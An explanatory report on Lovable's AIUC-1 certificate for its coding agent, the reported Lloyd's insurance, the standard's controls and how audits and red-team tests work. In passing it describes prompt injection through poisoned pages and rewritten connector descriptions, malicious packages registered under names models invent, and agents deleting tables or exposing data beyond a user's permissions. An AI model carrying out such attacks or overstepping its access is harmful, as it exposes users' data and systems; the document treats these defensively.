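# Lovable's AIUC-1 certification and the Lloyd's-backed insurance for AI agents

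## What was announced, and who is involved?

AIUC-1 is a private standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks without a person directing each step. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco startup, writes the standard, issues certificates under it and sells insurance against the harm that agents cause. Lovable (2026), a Swedish company whose AI builds software from plain-language requests, announced on 22 July that it was the first coding agent platform to earn the certificate. Coding agents write, run and change software on their own to achieve a user's goal.

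The insurance was first reported about three weeks later, on 11 August, when The Next Web wrote in *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s* that customers who use a certified agent have cover through Lloyd's of London, a market in which groups of investors take on risks. Lovable's own announcement had not mentioned this cover. The certificate and the insurance are separate, and the evidence for each is different.

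### From the white paper to the August coverage

Lovable and AIUC took the first public step on 12 May 2026, when they released a joint white paper on the risks specific to coding agents, the case for a separate standard for them, and the measures Lovable already had in place. In an accompanying post on X, Lovable (2026) promised to be the first in its category to gain the certificate "this summer". In a post made the same minute, Lovable's chief executive, Anton Osika (2026), called the certificate "the only certification covering the risks of agentic coding".

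AIUC had put its name to a paper on Lovable's controls about ten weeks before it certified them, and Lovable had already publicly announced what the outcome would be. That need not be improper, since a company that has spent months preparing for an audit usually has a fair idea of whether it will pass. Still, the relationship is closer than most readers would expect from the phrase "independently verified", which Lovable used in July.

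Schellman, an outside firm that AIUC has approved to collect and assess evidence against the standard, was to carry out the audit. In *Lovable is now the first AI coding platform certified to AIUC-1*, Gustafsson (2026) told Lovable's users that "an accredited, independent auditor" had reviewed the company against 75 agent risks and 51 requirements, but did not name the auditor. Gustafsson also wrote that Lovable must go through new tests every quarter to keep the certificate.

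In its short main announcement, also of 22 July, Lovable argued that a coding agent carries risks that a chatbot does not, because it produces executable code that touches live systems, handles real people's data and runs with nobody watching. Lovable referred readers to the white paper for details. Two days later, in *Enterprise features July roundup* (2026), a post for corporate customers, Lovable added that a company must pass adversarial testing to earn the certificate. In these tests, testers deliberately try to make the agent fail, leak data or act without permission.

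The certificate therefore dates from July, although people often place it in August, probably because of how The Next Web reported it. Its article of 11 August gave no date for the certificate and covered it together with two newer product launches, both of which appear on Lovable's blog after the July roundup. One was a "trust centre", a security page that each app published on Lovable can now show to prospective buyers. The other was a feature that lets an app's users connect their own Google or Slack accounts, so that the app works with each person's own permissions instead of one shared password. On 12 August, Lovable announced that it had raised $400 million and listed the certificate among its recent achievements, which put it in the August news again.

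The Next Web argued that all three items make an app easier to sell to corporate purchasing departments, but that none of them improves the code. This slightly understates the value of the third item, since individual permissions are more secure than a shared credential. The article still seems right about why Lovable wanted the certificate, and the company's recent growth supports that explanation.

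### Lovable

Anton Osika and Fabian Hedin founded Lovable in 2023. According to AI Engineer's *Lovable*, a company profile from November 2026, the company grew out of GPT Engineer, Osika's free tool, which asked clarifying questions about a software idea and then generated the code. The tool ran from a command line, which limited it to programmers. The founders built a browser version for non-programmers and launched it as Lovable in November 2024.

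A user starts by describing the app they want. OpenAI, whose ChatGPT can pass work to Lovable, gives the example of a booking app for a small clinic, with a calendar of free times and confirmation emails. Lovable's agent sets up a project, writes the code and shows a live preview as it works. The user can then ask for changes, such as moving the calendar, adding a second doctor or sending a reminder the day before an appointment. The user can open the code to see what each request changed, but doesn't have to. Finally, the user publishes the app to a public web address.

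Lovable produces a complete application which, according to its documentation, includes the pages that visitors see, the server-side code behind them, a database, a login system and connections to other services. The clinic would get a working system containing patients' names and appointments, built by someone who may not know what an access rule is. Lovable usually runs the finished app as well. According to AI Engineer, it hosts published apps and supplies a built-in backend with a database, file storage and user sign-in. A team with engineers can copy the code and run it elsewhere, but it has to move its data separately.

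The Lovable platform consists of the agent and the service around it. Customers use it to make generated apps, such as the clinic's booking system. Lovable tells its users that its AIUC-1 commitments cover the platform but not the apps made with it.

Lovable's agent runs on models from several outside companies and, as Lovable explained in August, uses the model best suited to each part of the work. The selection changes often. Going by the order of Lovable's blog posts, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 both arrived on the platform after the July certificate. An auditor who examined the agent in early summer therefore examined a different set of models, which is a good argument for quarterly retesting.

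The company has grown very fast. Osika counted 40 million projects in May 2026. The total had passed 60 million by August, and in November Lovable reported 70 million, along with more than a billion monthly visits to the apps built with it. In June, The Next Web's *Lovable hit $500 million in revenue with 146 employees* reported that revenue figure as an annualised rate, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. In September, Constantin (2026), in *Lovable says two-thirds of the Fortune 500 use it*, reported from a conference in Amsterdam that Hedin, the chief technology officer, put revenue at $600 million, presumably also an annualised rate. The August funding round valued the company at $13.3 billion.

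About 80% of the people who build on Lovable describe themselves as non-technical. All of these usage and revenue figures come from Lovable, and The Next Web noted in June that nobody outside the company had audited the ones it published then. The 80% figure matters more for a security certificate than revenue does, and even if the true share were much lower, a very large number of people would still be publishing software they cannot check.

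Lovable said in August that it had reached employees at nearly two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. That is a weaker claim than saying two-thirds of those companies had signed a contract. Hedin told the Amsterdam audience that staff find the tool themselves and build things with it, and that their employers eventually come to Lovable with thousands of apps and ask what to do about them. Deutsche Telekom alone has built more than 2,000. Hedin said that security teams sometimes worry about all this new code, "rightfully so". Lovable sought the certificate for these teams, who have to decide whether to approve a tool that their colleagues already use. In the post, Gustafsson offers them "the paper trail to back it up".

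### AIUC

AIUC launched publicly on 23 July 2025 with $15 million from investors. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), an article in Fortune, introduced its three founders. Rune Kvist, the chief executive, joined the AI company Anthropic in 2022 as its first product and go-to-market hire. Brandon Wang, the chief technology officer, had earlier founded a consumer underwriting business. (Underwriting means assessing a risk, pricing it and agreeing to cover it.) Rajiv Dattani led work on the global insurance sector as a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, then became chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models before their release.

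Nat Friedman's fund led the investment, and the other backers included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. Friedman ran GitHub when it launched Copilot, an early AI assistant for programmers, and Kvist recalled that Friedman's customers "were wary of adopting it" because of the legal risks around intellectual property. Friedman had been looking for an AI insurance startup for a couple of years when he met the founders. AIUC has since raised more money. *AIUC $40m*, a September commentary (Neely, 2026), put the amount it had raised at $40 million and described the company's premise that a $20 coding agent can do $200 million of damage.

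The company sells a standard, an audit and insurance, which Insurance Journal described at the launch in AIUC's own terms. The standard, AIUC-1, turns existing frameworks from the US government, the EU and others into requirements that an auditor can check. AIUC often compares it to SOC 2, the auditor's report that software companies commonly use to show customers that they protect data. The audit tests an agent against the standard. In 2025 AIUC said it did this work itself, but Gustafsson's post a year later attributes it to an accredited outside auditor, so the arrangement had either changed or become clearer. The insurance covers AI vendors and their customers for liability if an agent fails.

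Insurance pricing is meant to link the three. A vendor whose agent does well in the audit gets insurance on better terms, much as a driver pays less to insure a car with airbags, so the vendor has a financial reason to fix whatever the auditor finds. Kvist's favourite precedents come from the history of insurance, including the crash tests that car insurers developed. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing," he told Goldman, "it's independent bodies." The comparison fits in that car insurers had a reason to find out which cars were dangerous, but it is less exact because AIUC also sells its certificate to the makers of the products being tested.

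Goldman gave two examples of what a policy might pay for: a sales agent that exposes customers' personal information, and an assistant at a financial firm that invents a policy or misquotes tax rules. Both examples involve agents that deal with the public or its data, rather than agents that write software, whose mistakes may go unnoticed in a generated app for months before anyone exploits them.

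### A certificate and an insurance policy

For a certificate, an auditor examines a product over a certain period, compares it with a written list of requirements, and reports that the stated controls were in place and passed testing. If one of those controls later fails, the certificate does not entitle anyone to money.

An insurer takes a premium and agrees to cover defined kinds of loss, up to a limit, for the parties named in the policy. Whether it must pay depends on whether the loss fits that definition, regardless of how good the agent's controls were. The policy doesn't settle who was legally to blame. As The Next Web put it, insurance "just makes someone contractually responsible for the cost".

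Suppose a company lets its staff use Lovable, and the agent exposes a table of customer records. If there is only a certificate, the head of security can show the board that an auditor had assessed the supplier's controls, which may help them keep their job. The law and the contract with Lovable determine who pays for lawyers and for notifying the customers. If there is also an insurance policy, somebody can make a claim. The policy's wording determines whether the company is insured or only Lovable is, whether a leak by the agent is covered, and how much the insurer will pay.

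AIUC-1 certification and insurance are separate, and an AI agent can have either one without the other. The Next Web treated them as one package ("Certification and liability arrive together"), but its article named no insurer, coverage limit or policyholder. The mention of Lloyd's doesn't identify the insurer, because Lloyd's is a marketplace and groups of investors within it pay the claims.

Lovable did not mention insurance in the announcement of 22 July, in Gustafsson's post of the same day, in the roundup for corporate customers or in the funding announcement of 12 August. If its customers had free cover from Lloyd's, Lovable would have good reason to advertise it, since it is trying to win over nervous security departments. The omission suggests that customers do not have this cover but does not prove it, because policies often come with confidentiality terms and Lovable may have left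 the subject to AIUC.

Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reported that AIUC described the insurance at launch as something it would offer AI companies so that they could protect their corporate customers, with policies covering up to $50 million in losses. On that description, an AI company has to take out a policy, as well as being certified, before its customers have any protection. Lovable has not said in any of those four posts whether it took one out.

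## What does the standard require of a coding agent?

A coding agent often acts before anyone reviews its output, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does no harm until someone reads it and acts on it. The agent writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, and it may do this while connected to a real database or email account. NVIDIA points out in its guidance on isolating such agents that they run arbitrary code by design, since an agent that works from tests has to execute its code to see the results. OWASP, a software security non-profit, adds in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that many developers leave their agents on "auto-accept", which lets the agents install packages, change files and use the network with the developer's full permissions.

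This creates two separate problems. The agent can do damage while it works, for instance by deleting a table or sending a password to the wrong place. It can also finish without incident but leave a security flaw in the app that nobody finds until strangers start using it. Protecting against one problem does little to prevent the other. A sandbox (a closed-off environment where code can't affect anything outside) will stop an agent from wiping a disk, but an app built inside a perfect sandbox can still show every customer's record to anyone who asks. AIUC-1 has rules for both problems, while NVIDIA's guidance deals only with the first and leaves faulty output to the user.

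### What can go wrong

The white paper that Lovable and AIUC published in May sorted 75 risks into 13 categories and gave priority to seven domains. Lovable's July announcement described the standard's coverage more loosely. Lovable named secrets management, secure defaults for generated code, sandboxed execution, human oversight and enterprise governance. Moras, in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*, writing for the maker of another coding tool, added the security of connections to outside tools, and agents' identity and permissions. Each of these areas has failures that are easy to picture:

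- Secrets: an agent building a shop needs to call a payment service, so it writes the service's key straight into the code. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that agents may do this instead of fetching the key from a secure store. If the code runs in the browser, every visitor now has the key.
- Generated code: a login form builds its database command out of whatever the visitor types, and one visitor types part of a command.
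- Sandboxing: someone asks an agent to "clean up" a project folder. Without a boundary around the folder, as Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* explains, the agent can destroy anything its user can reach.
- Human oversight: an agent copies a flawed pattern into dozens of projects before anyone notices, a risk that AWS puts down to the speed at which agents write.
- Outside tools: a company approves a calendar connector, and the supplier later rewrites the connector's description so that it instructs agents to copy data elsewhere.
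- Identity and permissions: a junior employee asks for a staff list, and the agent, which runs under an administrator's account, includes the salaries.
- Governance: the vendor swaps the underlying model, the new one writes weaker login code, and nobody can say who approved the change.

Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, can trigger several of these. An agent that reads a poisoned web page may leak a key, misuse a connector or delete a folder, depending on what it has access to. Many of the standard's controls therefore limit what an agent can access, and don't rely on the agent to notice the attack.

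### Six principles and 51 requirements

AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* contains the full text of the July release. The company sent this response on 22 July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. AIUC groups its requirements under six principles, each labeled with a letter.

| Principle | Requirements | A requirement that matters for coding agents |
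|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | Prevent leakage of credentials and secrets (A008) |
| B. Security | 10 | Promote secure patterns in generated code (B010) |
| C. Safety | 12 | Test internally before deploying changes (C002) |
| D. Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls (D003) |
| E. Accountability | 15 | Monitor third-party access (E009) |
| F. Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyber attacks (F001) |

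Each requirement states an outcome in a sentence or two, followed by specific measures that AIUC divides into "shoulds" and "mays". The shoulds are the core of the requirement, and the mays are optional additional controls. The July text contains roughly 120 shoulds and 65 mays. AIUC's public registry lists only about 130 controls because it groups some of these measures under a single number.

This division matters more than the headline figure of 51 because several of the measures a security department would ask about first are optional.

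In an appendix to the same submission, AIUC also treats five whole requirements as optional: flagging high-risk outputs for human review (C007), monitoring risk categories (C008), letting users give feedback and intervene in real time (C009), running a quality management system (E013) and documenting the system for outsiders (E017). Before the July revision, Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium behind the standard, described every requirement under data and privacy, reliability, and society as mandatory.

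According to Resilient Cyber, AIUC also scopes the requirements by what a product can do, so an agent that only produces text has a different list from one that runs code and browses the web. Some requirements were plainly written with customer-service bots in mind. Under C010, for example, outside experts test for "distressed outputs" and "angry responses", which are not the main worry with a tool that writes database code.

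Lovable told its users that the auditor had reviewed it against all 51 requirements. Some of those are optional, so either Lovable took on more than it had to, or 51 is the number of requirements in the standard rather than the number the auditor checked.

The "should" statements also leave companies a lot of room. Most consist of a general instruction followed by "for example" and a list of ways to carry it out, often joined by "or", so two companies can meet the same control with measures of very different strength. AIUC has a fair reason for this, since a fixed list of techniques would go out of date within months and suit some products badly. But it means a buyer learns less from knowing that a company meets A008 than from seeing the evidence for it.

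AIUC revises the standard every quarter. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, a copy of the framework as of January 2026, lists 49 requirements. By then, AIUC had merged E007, on change approvals, into E004, and E014, on transparency reports, into E017. It has since added two requirements, A008 and B010, which both deal with problems typical of coding agents.

Some titles also changed between January and July. "Protect model deployment environment" became "Protect AI system deployment environment", and "Log model activity" became "Log AI system activity". The broader titles make sense because an agent's behaviour depends on its tools, permissions and instructions as well as its model.

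The July release is dated the 15th, and Lovable announced its certificate on the 22nd. A company can't prepare for a new requirement in a week, so Lovable presumably knew about the new requirements beforehand, most likely through its work with AIUC on the white paper.

### Credentials and secrets: A008

A secret is any string that grants access, such as a password, a key for a payment service, or a token that lets an app send email on someone's behalf. A008 requires the company to detect secrets and prevent them from leaking through inputs, outputs, logs and storage. It has three core controls, which cover successive stages of a secret's path through the system.

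The first deals with what users type. Users often paste keys into the chat because the agent has told them it needs one. AIUC suggests scanning prompts for strings that look like credentials, either by matching known formats or by measuring how random the characters are. The company must also decide what to do when it finds one, such as warning the user or refusing to save the text.

The second control is meant to keep secrets out of the code the agent writes. AIUC offers three ways to do this. The company can instruct the model to refer to a key by name and keep the key itself in a separate store. It can scan the finished files for credential patterns. Or it can block or flag a file that contains a secret before saving it.

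A scan is a stronger safeguard than an instruction because it runs every time, while an instruction only lowers the chance of a mistake. *The VibeSec Reckoning*, a 2026 article for software teams, recommends giving the agent the security rules at the start, then checking its output with tools that behave the same way every time. AIUC joins its examples with "or", so a company could in principle pass this control with instructions alone, though an auditor might well want more.

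The third covers credentials that users deliberately give the agent so that it can connect to their services. AIUC's examples include encrypting them, limiting each one to a specific tool or session, and fetching a key only when it is needed so that it never appears in the text the model reads. NVIDIA recommends much the same, which it calls secret injection. Keeping keys out of that text is a strong measure because a prompt injection can't make an agent reveal a key it never received.

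A008 is weaker on logs. The requirement mentions them, but its specific measure for keeping secrets out of logs and conversation history is optional (a "may"). A separate logging requirement, E015, includes "data sanitation" among its core measures and probably covers part of the gap. Still, no core control under A008 clearly prevents a key that a user pasted by mistake from ending up in a stored conversation that support staff can read.

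### Secure patterns in generated code: B010

B010 is the requirement most relevant to what Lovable sells. AIUC asks companies to "promote secure patterns and prevent known vulnerabilities in generated code", and again lists three core controls.

One requirement covers common website weaknesses. The classic example is SQL injection. A poorly written login page inserts the visitor's text into a database command, so a visitor who types a fragment of a command can change its meaning and perhaps log in without a password. The decades-old fix is to send the command and the visitor's text separately (a "parameterized query"), so the database never treats the text as an instruction. AIUC wants the agent to do this by default. It also asks for safeguards against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker enters code in a field such as a name, and the code runs in the browser of anyone who views that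 name.

Another requirement covers logins and permissions. The agent should use established login libraries, avoid inventing its own cryptography, and add access checks so that each user gets only the access they need. Access checks are harder to get right than protection against SQL injection. A parameterized query is safe in any app, but the correct access rule depends on who should see what, which the agent may not know.

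The last core control deals with dependencies, the packages of code that nearly every app borrows from public registries. Agents sometimes invent the names of packages that don't exist. Securely Built's *Your AI Coding Assistant Has Root Access (And That Should Terrify You)* describes how an attacker can exploit this by finding a name that models tend to make up and registering a malicious package under it. The next agent to invent that name installs the malicious code. How often models repeat a particular name matters more for this attack than how often they invent names overall, because a name that keeps recurring is worth registering even if invented names are rare. Typosquatting is a related attack that uses names that differ from a popular package's name by a letter or two.

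AIUC suggests verifying that each package exists before including it, avoiding abandoned or look-alike packages, and not simply requesting the latest version. The existence check stops working once an attacker registers the missing package's name, because the package then exists. Checking a package's age or publisher would catch more of these malicious packages, but AIUC lists neither check.

GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) describes one way a platform can do this kind of work automatically. When an outside agent such as Claude or Codex writes code in a GitHub repository, GitHub now analyses the code for vulnerabilities, compares new dependencies with a database of published security warnings and scans for secrets. These checks run outside the model. The dependency check has a similar limitation, though, because a malicious package that appeared yesterday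 won't be in the database yet.

B010 also lists three optional safeguards (marked "may"): safer handling of login sessions, defensive practices such as checking user input and limiting repeated requests, and keeping personal data out of the generated app's logs. It is a little surprising that input checking is optional, since most programmers would call it basic. AIUC sets no limit on the share of generated apps that may contain a flaw, so B010 requires safeguards but leaves their results to testing.

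### Sandboxes and outside access: B006.3 and E009

B006 covers the agent's own behaviour. Its core controls require technical limits on which services the agent can reach, and monitoring that raises an alert when the agent tries to exceed them. B006.3, which is optional, covers "additional safeguards to contain runtime risk". AIUC's examples are sandboxes with limits on files, network and credentials, checks on each tool call before it runs, alerts when a connector's definition changes after approval, and scans of the agent's configuration files for hidden instructions. Because these are examples, a company could adopt B006.3 without sandboxing by choosing one of the other safeguards.

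The standard mentions both sandboxed execution and human oversight, which Lovable named in its announcement, but the core controls don't guarantee that a certified agent has either.

Lovable seems to use sandboxes. Adversa AI's *Lovable Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by a security vendor, describes an agent with full authority over files, database, logins and deployment "within each project sandbox". Such a sandbox protects other customers' projects from the agent, which is valuable on a platform with tens of millions of projects, but it doesn't protect the project the agent is working on.

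E009 covers outside services and people who connect to the system. Its core controls require the company to record who connected, when, from where, and what they looked at. Alerts on unusual patterns are supplemental. A company that adds them should look for patterns such as an unexpected volume of requests or a credential used outside its approved purpose, and send each alert to a named person who has to deal with it.

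Suppose an attacker steals the token that links Lovable to a customer's file store and starts downloading everything overnight. An investigator could reconstruct the theft afterwards with the core controls alone, but the alerts might allow someone to stop it while it is happening.

### Tool calls and connections between agents

A tool call is a request by the agent to do something beyond writing text, such as running a command, querying a database or sending a message. D003 has three core controls on tool calls, which are among the firmest in the standard. The agent may use only approved tools, and the system must check the details of each call before carrying it out (D003.1). The company must also set rate limits and transaction caps (D003.2) and record every call (D003.3). Human approval for sensitive operations (D003.4) is optional.

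AIUC's example for the Financial Stability Board is an agent that tries to issue a refund without authority. The list of approved tools would block the attempt if refunds are off limits, and the cap would limit the loss if they are not. D004 requires an outside tester to attempt unauthorised actions at least every three months to check whether these limits work.

The refund example makes the controls look somewhat more effective than they are. A coding agent has to be able to change a database's structure to build an app, so the command that deletes a table will often be on the approved list. A rate limit doesn't help either, since one call is enough to delete the table. In that case, D003.4 would make the difference, because the system stops and asks a person first.

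None of AIUC-1's core controls requires a person to approve an agent's action before the agent takes it. They do require people to approve changes to the agent itself. Under E004, for instance, a named person has to sign off on a new model. AIUC may have judged that constant approval requests would defeat the purpose of an agent, and that users would click through them anyway. NVIDIA makes a related point when it rejects approving an action once and then letting it run many times. A rule limited to irreversible actions would avoid most of these problems. D003.4 comes close to such a rule, but it is optional.

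The April 2026 revision had already covered how agents connect to other systems, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets an agent use outside tools without custom code for each. In the July text, the main rules for these connections are in B008. Its core controls require whoever connects to prove their identity, limit their access to what they need, and require encryption on every channel, including those between agents. D003 and B006 add that an agent should use only approved MCP servers.

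Stronger measures are supplemental, such as cryptographic signatures on messages between agents, a unique, verifiable identity for each agent, permissions that last only as long as one subtask, and full records of which agent delegated what to which. Moras is right that the requirements for coding agents cover agent identity and permissions, among other areas, but much of the detail is in optional provisions of A003, which are worded with "may".

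These connection rules establish who is at the other end, but not whether what arrives is harmless. If a colleague shares a document containing a hidden instruction, it still reaches the agent through an authenticated, encrypted connection. B002 covers detecting adversarial input like this, and D003 covers limiting the damage.

The July wording is the one to use for judging what Lovable met when it was certified that month, since the next quarterly revision was not due until 15 October 2026. To find out what Lovable has to meet now, a buyer can compare that wording with AIUC's public changelog, especially for measures that were still optional ("may") in July.

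### How often is AI-written code insecure?

Several measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that B010 addresses a common problem, although they measure different things and their numbers don't combine.

CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, compared AI-generated and human code in 470 proposed changes to open-source projects. Docker reports that the December 2025 study found 2.74 times as many security vulnerabilities in the AI-generated code. It is a strength that the sample came from real projects, but the ratio doesn't show how common vulnerabilities were. People may also give AI different kinds of work than they do themselves, which would explain part of the gap. Both CodeRabbit and Docker sell products that address the problem.

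SecureVibeBench is stricter. It sets agents 105 programming tasks in C and C++, drawn from 41 open-source projects that take part in OSS-Fuzz, a bug-hunting service. An agent succeeds only if its code both works and is secure. The best agent succeeded on 23.8% of the tasks, according to NameOcean's *The Reality Check Week*. Not all of the failed code was vulnerable, because some of it simply didn't work. C and C++ also make it easy to mishandle memory, an error that rarely arises in the languages normally used for web apps, so the result is a warning about agents in general but a poor guide to Lovable's.

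Figures on finished products and everyday code are lower. NameOcean reports that the cloud security company Wiz found significant security issues in 20% of AI-built apps. *The VibeSec Reckoning* puts the share of AI-generated code with confirmed vulnerabilities at 25%. Both figures depend heavily on what counts as a vulnerability and how thoroughly someone looked for one, so their similarity may be a coincidence.

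Daniel Vaughan's *The Security Decisions AI Agents Make* (2026) provides the most useful comparison for understanding B010. It examines how two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, handle security when nobody asks for it. The framework, the ready-made code on which a programmer builds an app, made a large difference. Apps built on Next.js, a flexible framework for websites, met 73–75% of the security expectations. Those built on FastAPI, which enforces more checks automatically, scored about 20 percentage points higher. Vaughan concludes that developers should steer agents towards frameworks with safe defaults.

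The two agents also handled dependencies differently. Claude Code tended to import outside packages for tasks such as password hashing, while Codex assembled the same functions from Python's standard library. Vaughan doesn't consider either approach better, but they carry different risks under B010. Each imported package could be a bad choice, and each function assembled by hand could contain a security mistake.

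The framework result is encouraging for a platform such as Lovable. A programmer using Codex can pick any framework, but most of Lovable's customers use whatever they are given. Lovable can therefore improve millions of apps at once by choosing safer defaults, though a bad default would spread just as widely.

None of these studies tested Lovable's agent or compared agents before and after they adopted B010, so they don't show how much the requirement helps. Models have also changed since the studies were done. CodeRabbit's study is a year old, Vaughan's comparison is from April, and Lovable now uses different models. AWS noted that most coding agents now have safety mechanisms that make the worst outcomes less likely, but called those mechanisms imperfect. Today's rates may well be lower, but mistakes in access rules that depend on what the customer intended won't decline as quickly as textbook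 mistakes such as SQL injection.

### From a request to a deployed app

Suppose a sales manager at a small firm types, "Build me a customer database with a login." The manager attaches a spreadsheet of 3,000 customers and pastes in the key for the firm's email service so the app can send reminders.

Controls apply before the agent has written anything. Lovable has to filter the input (B005) and check it for credentials (A008), so it should spot the key and warn the manager, refuse to save it or handle it in some other defined way. Lovable must also have told customers how it uses and stores their data (A001). The standard doesn't require Lovable to flag the spreadsheet. AIUC's control on personal data (A006) covers leaks through the agent's outputs and logs, and it is up to the firm to decide whether the manager was allowed to upload the file.

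The agent then plans the work and may read outside material, such as the email service's instructions. If somebody has hidden a malicious command there, Lovable's monitoring should detect it (B002), and the limits on tools should restrict what the command can do (D003). The standard includes both controls because either could fail.

Under B010, the agent should next write code that sends commands and the visitor's text to the database separately, displays customer names in a way that can't run as code, and uses an established library for login. Under A008, it should keep the email key out of the files. If it adds a package to format dates, it should confirm that the package exists. A malicious package with a plausible name could still pass this check.

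The agent runs what it has built to see whether it works. The core of B006 limits it to approved services, and a sandbox under B006.3 would contain any accident, if Lovable has adopted that control for the certificate. Suppose the agent decides that the customer table has the wrong structure, deletes it and creates a new one. During the first build that's harmless, because the manager still has the spreadsheet. Six months later, when the manager asks for a new column, the same action would delete half a year of notes. The core controls treat the two cases alike. Only the optional approval step, D003.4, would require the system to ask for approval before deleting the table.

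The hardest part is deciding who may see which customers. According to Adversa AI, apps built with Lovable connect directly from the visitor's browser to the database, using a credential that anyone can read in the page. The credential is public by design and only identifies the app, so A008 doesn't apply to it. But this setup makes the data's security depend almost entirely on row-level security, the database rules that decide which rows each user may read or change. If those rules are missing, anyone who copies the credential can request the whole customer table without logging in.

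AIUC's July text never mentions row-level security. Its closest example, in B010, is "access control checks and least-privilege patterns by default". An agent that follows this will probably write some rule, but it may not be the right one. "Any logged-in user may read all customers" suits a firm with five trusted salespeople. If the manager later lets customers log in to check their own orders, the same rule causes a data breach, because each customer can then read everyone else's details.

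The manager is unlikely to notice the flaw. The natural test is to open the preview, log in and check that the customers appear, which they do. Finding the flaw requires creating a second account or querying the database without any account, and someone who has never heard of access rules has no reason to try either. The standard's required tests don't include this particular app. C002 requires Lovable to test changes to its own system before release, and the outside testers probe the agent with their own scenarios.

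Finally, the manager presses "publish". Lovable will have a record of what the agent did (E015) and which outside services connected (E009), which would help an investigator later. The new login page may not limit how many passwords a visitor can try, because rate limits in generated code are optional under B010. Someone may also find a vulnerability after publication in a package that had seemed safe, which B010 doesn't cover because it applies only when the code is written.

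As BTW Media notes, Lovable's terms warn that AI output needs independent review and testing. For this app, the sales manager is responsible for both.

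## How is an agent tested and certified?

An AIUC-1 certification involves AIUC, an outside auditor and the company that wants the certificate. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, its July submission to the Financial Stability Board, says that accredited auditors assess the controls that apply to the agent, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the assessment. Schellman (2026) described the same division of work in February, when it became the first firm authorised to do the auditing.

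AIUC itself attacks the agent to see what breaks, while the auditor collects evidence and writes the report. Lovable calls its certificate "independently verified", which a reader might take to mean that the auditor runs the attacks.

### From scope to certificate

The company first chooses what to certify. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), written from the point of view of a manager at the audit firm Schellman, says organisations with several agents typically start with the riskiest. These are the agents that act most independently, see the most sensitive data or would do the most harm if they failed. According to *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, a page from another audit firm, Sensiba, the auditor also reviews the system's architecture at this stage and agrees with the company on what evidence the audit will need.

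AIUC's staff then carry out a gap assessment, comparing the company's policies, technical documents, safeguards and testing procedures with the standard to see what is missing. Afterwards, Sigman explains, they help the company fill the gaps, which can mean rewriting a policy, changing how a team works or building a new safeguard. This is an obvious conflict of interest, because AIUC will soon test and certify the company it is helping. Sensiba says its own auditors work through the gaps with the client, so the arrangement may vary between audit firms.

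Once the company has closed the gaps, AIUC tests the agent. If the tests reveal a weakness, the company can fix it before certification, so a certified agent may well have failed some tests first. That is fine, because the main benefit of testing is finding and fixing problems.

The auditor then compares all the evidence with the requirements, decides whether the agent conforms and sends the report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. AIUC, Schellman and Sensiba all say that AIUC decides whether to issue it, but Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, an article for the voice AI company ElevenLabs, says the auditor does. Limebear is probably treating the auditor's finding of conformity and AIUC's decision to issue the certificate as one step.

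Sigman estimates that most organisations finish in four to eight weeks. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry from a maker of customer-service agents, gives a maximum of ten. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, certified a voice agent in four weeks and needed under two hours of its own engineering work to set up the tests, according to Limebear. Its agent ran on ElevenLabs' certified platform, which meets up to 75% of the requirements before a customer begins.

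Lovable took about ten weeks from promising the certificate in May to announcing it in July, which fits these estimates, though it may have started earlier. The short timetable limits how long an auditor can see a new procedure in use. If a company writes one in the third week and the auditor reads the records in the seventh, those records cover only a month.

### What the auditor looks at

Lovable lists four kinds of evidence behind the requirements: documented policies, technical implementation, operational process and outside red-teaming. They answer different questions about the same safeguard. Take the rule against leaking passwords and keys:

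- The policy sets out what should happen when a user pastes a key into the chat.
- The technical implementation is the scanner that looks for keys, along with its settings.
- The operating process is what staff do when the scanner raises an alert, and the records show whether they did it.
- In the outside tests, somebody pastes in keys and then tries to get them back out.

AIUC drew a distinction for the Financial Stability Board between controls that are suitably designed and controls that work in the deployed system. A company could, for example, have an excellent policy but never switch on its scanner. An auditor can't tell from documents alone whether a control works. Sensiba writes that AIUC-1 requires the auditor to review production code, configuration and logs.

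Other firms describe the auditor's work in more modest terms. BSI, the British standards body, offers an "Operational Controls Audit", which its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* says covers governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Cursor says that Schellman, which audited its coding agents, reviewed the company's documented controls and validated the practices and implementations behind them. These descriptions are compatible, but a buyer can't tell from them how much code the auditors read.

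Not every requirement calls for all four kinds of evidence. Under both society requirements, for example, a company can "implement or document" guardrails against misuse. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser therefore advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society requirements, where documentation alone can sometimes be enough. He is a cybersecurity executive who has written about compliance certificates for years.

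AIUC decides which firms may act as auditors. A firm has to complete a "witness audit", a real audit carried out under observation, before it gets full accreditation. Sensiba had provisional status while its witness audit was under way, and named Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as the other firms in the scheme. No outside body supervises AIUC in this role. By contrast, separate accreditation bodies check the firms that issue certificates for ISO 42001, the international standard on how organisations manage AI.

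### Twelve months, with a test every quarter

According to Fin, a certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if the agent goes through technical tests at least every three months. The auditor returns once a year for a full audit. If Lovable's year began with the announcement on 22 July 2026, the first retest was due by late October, and others will follow around January and April 2027, before the next full audit in July.

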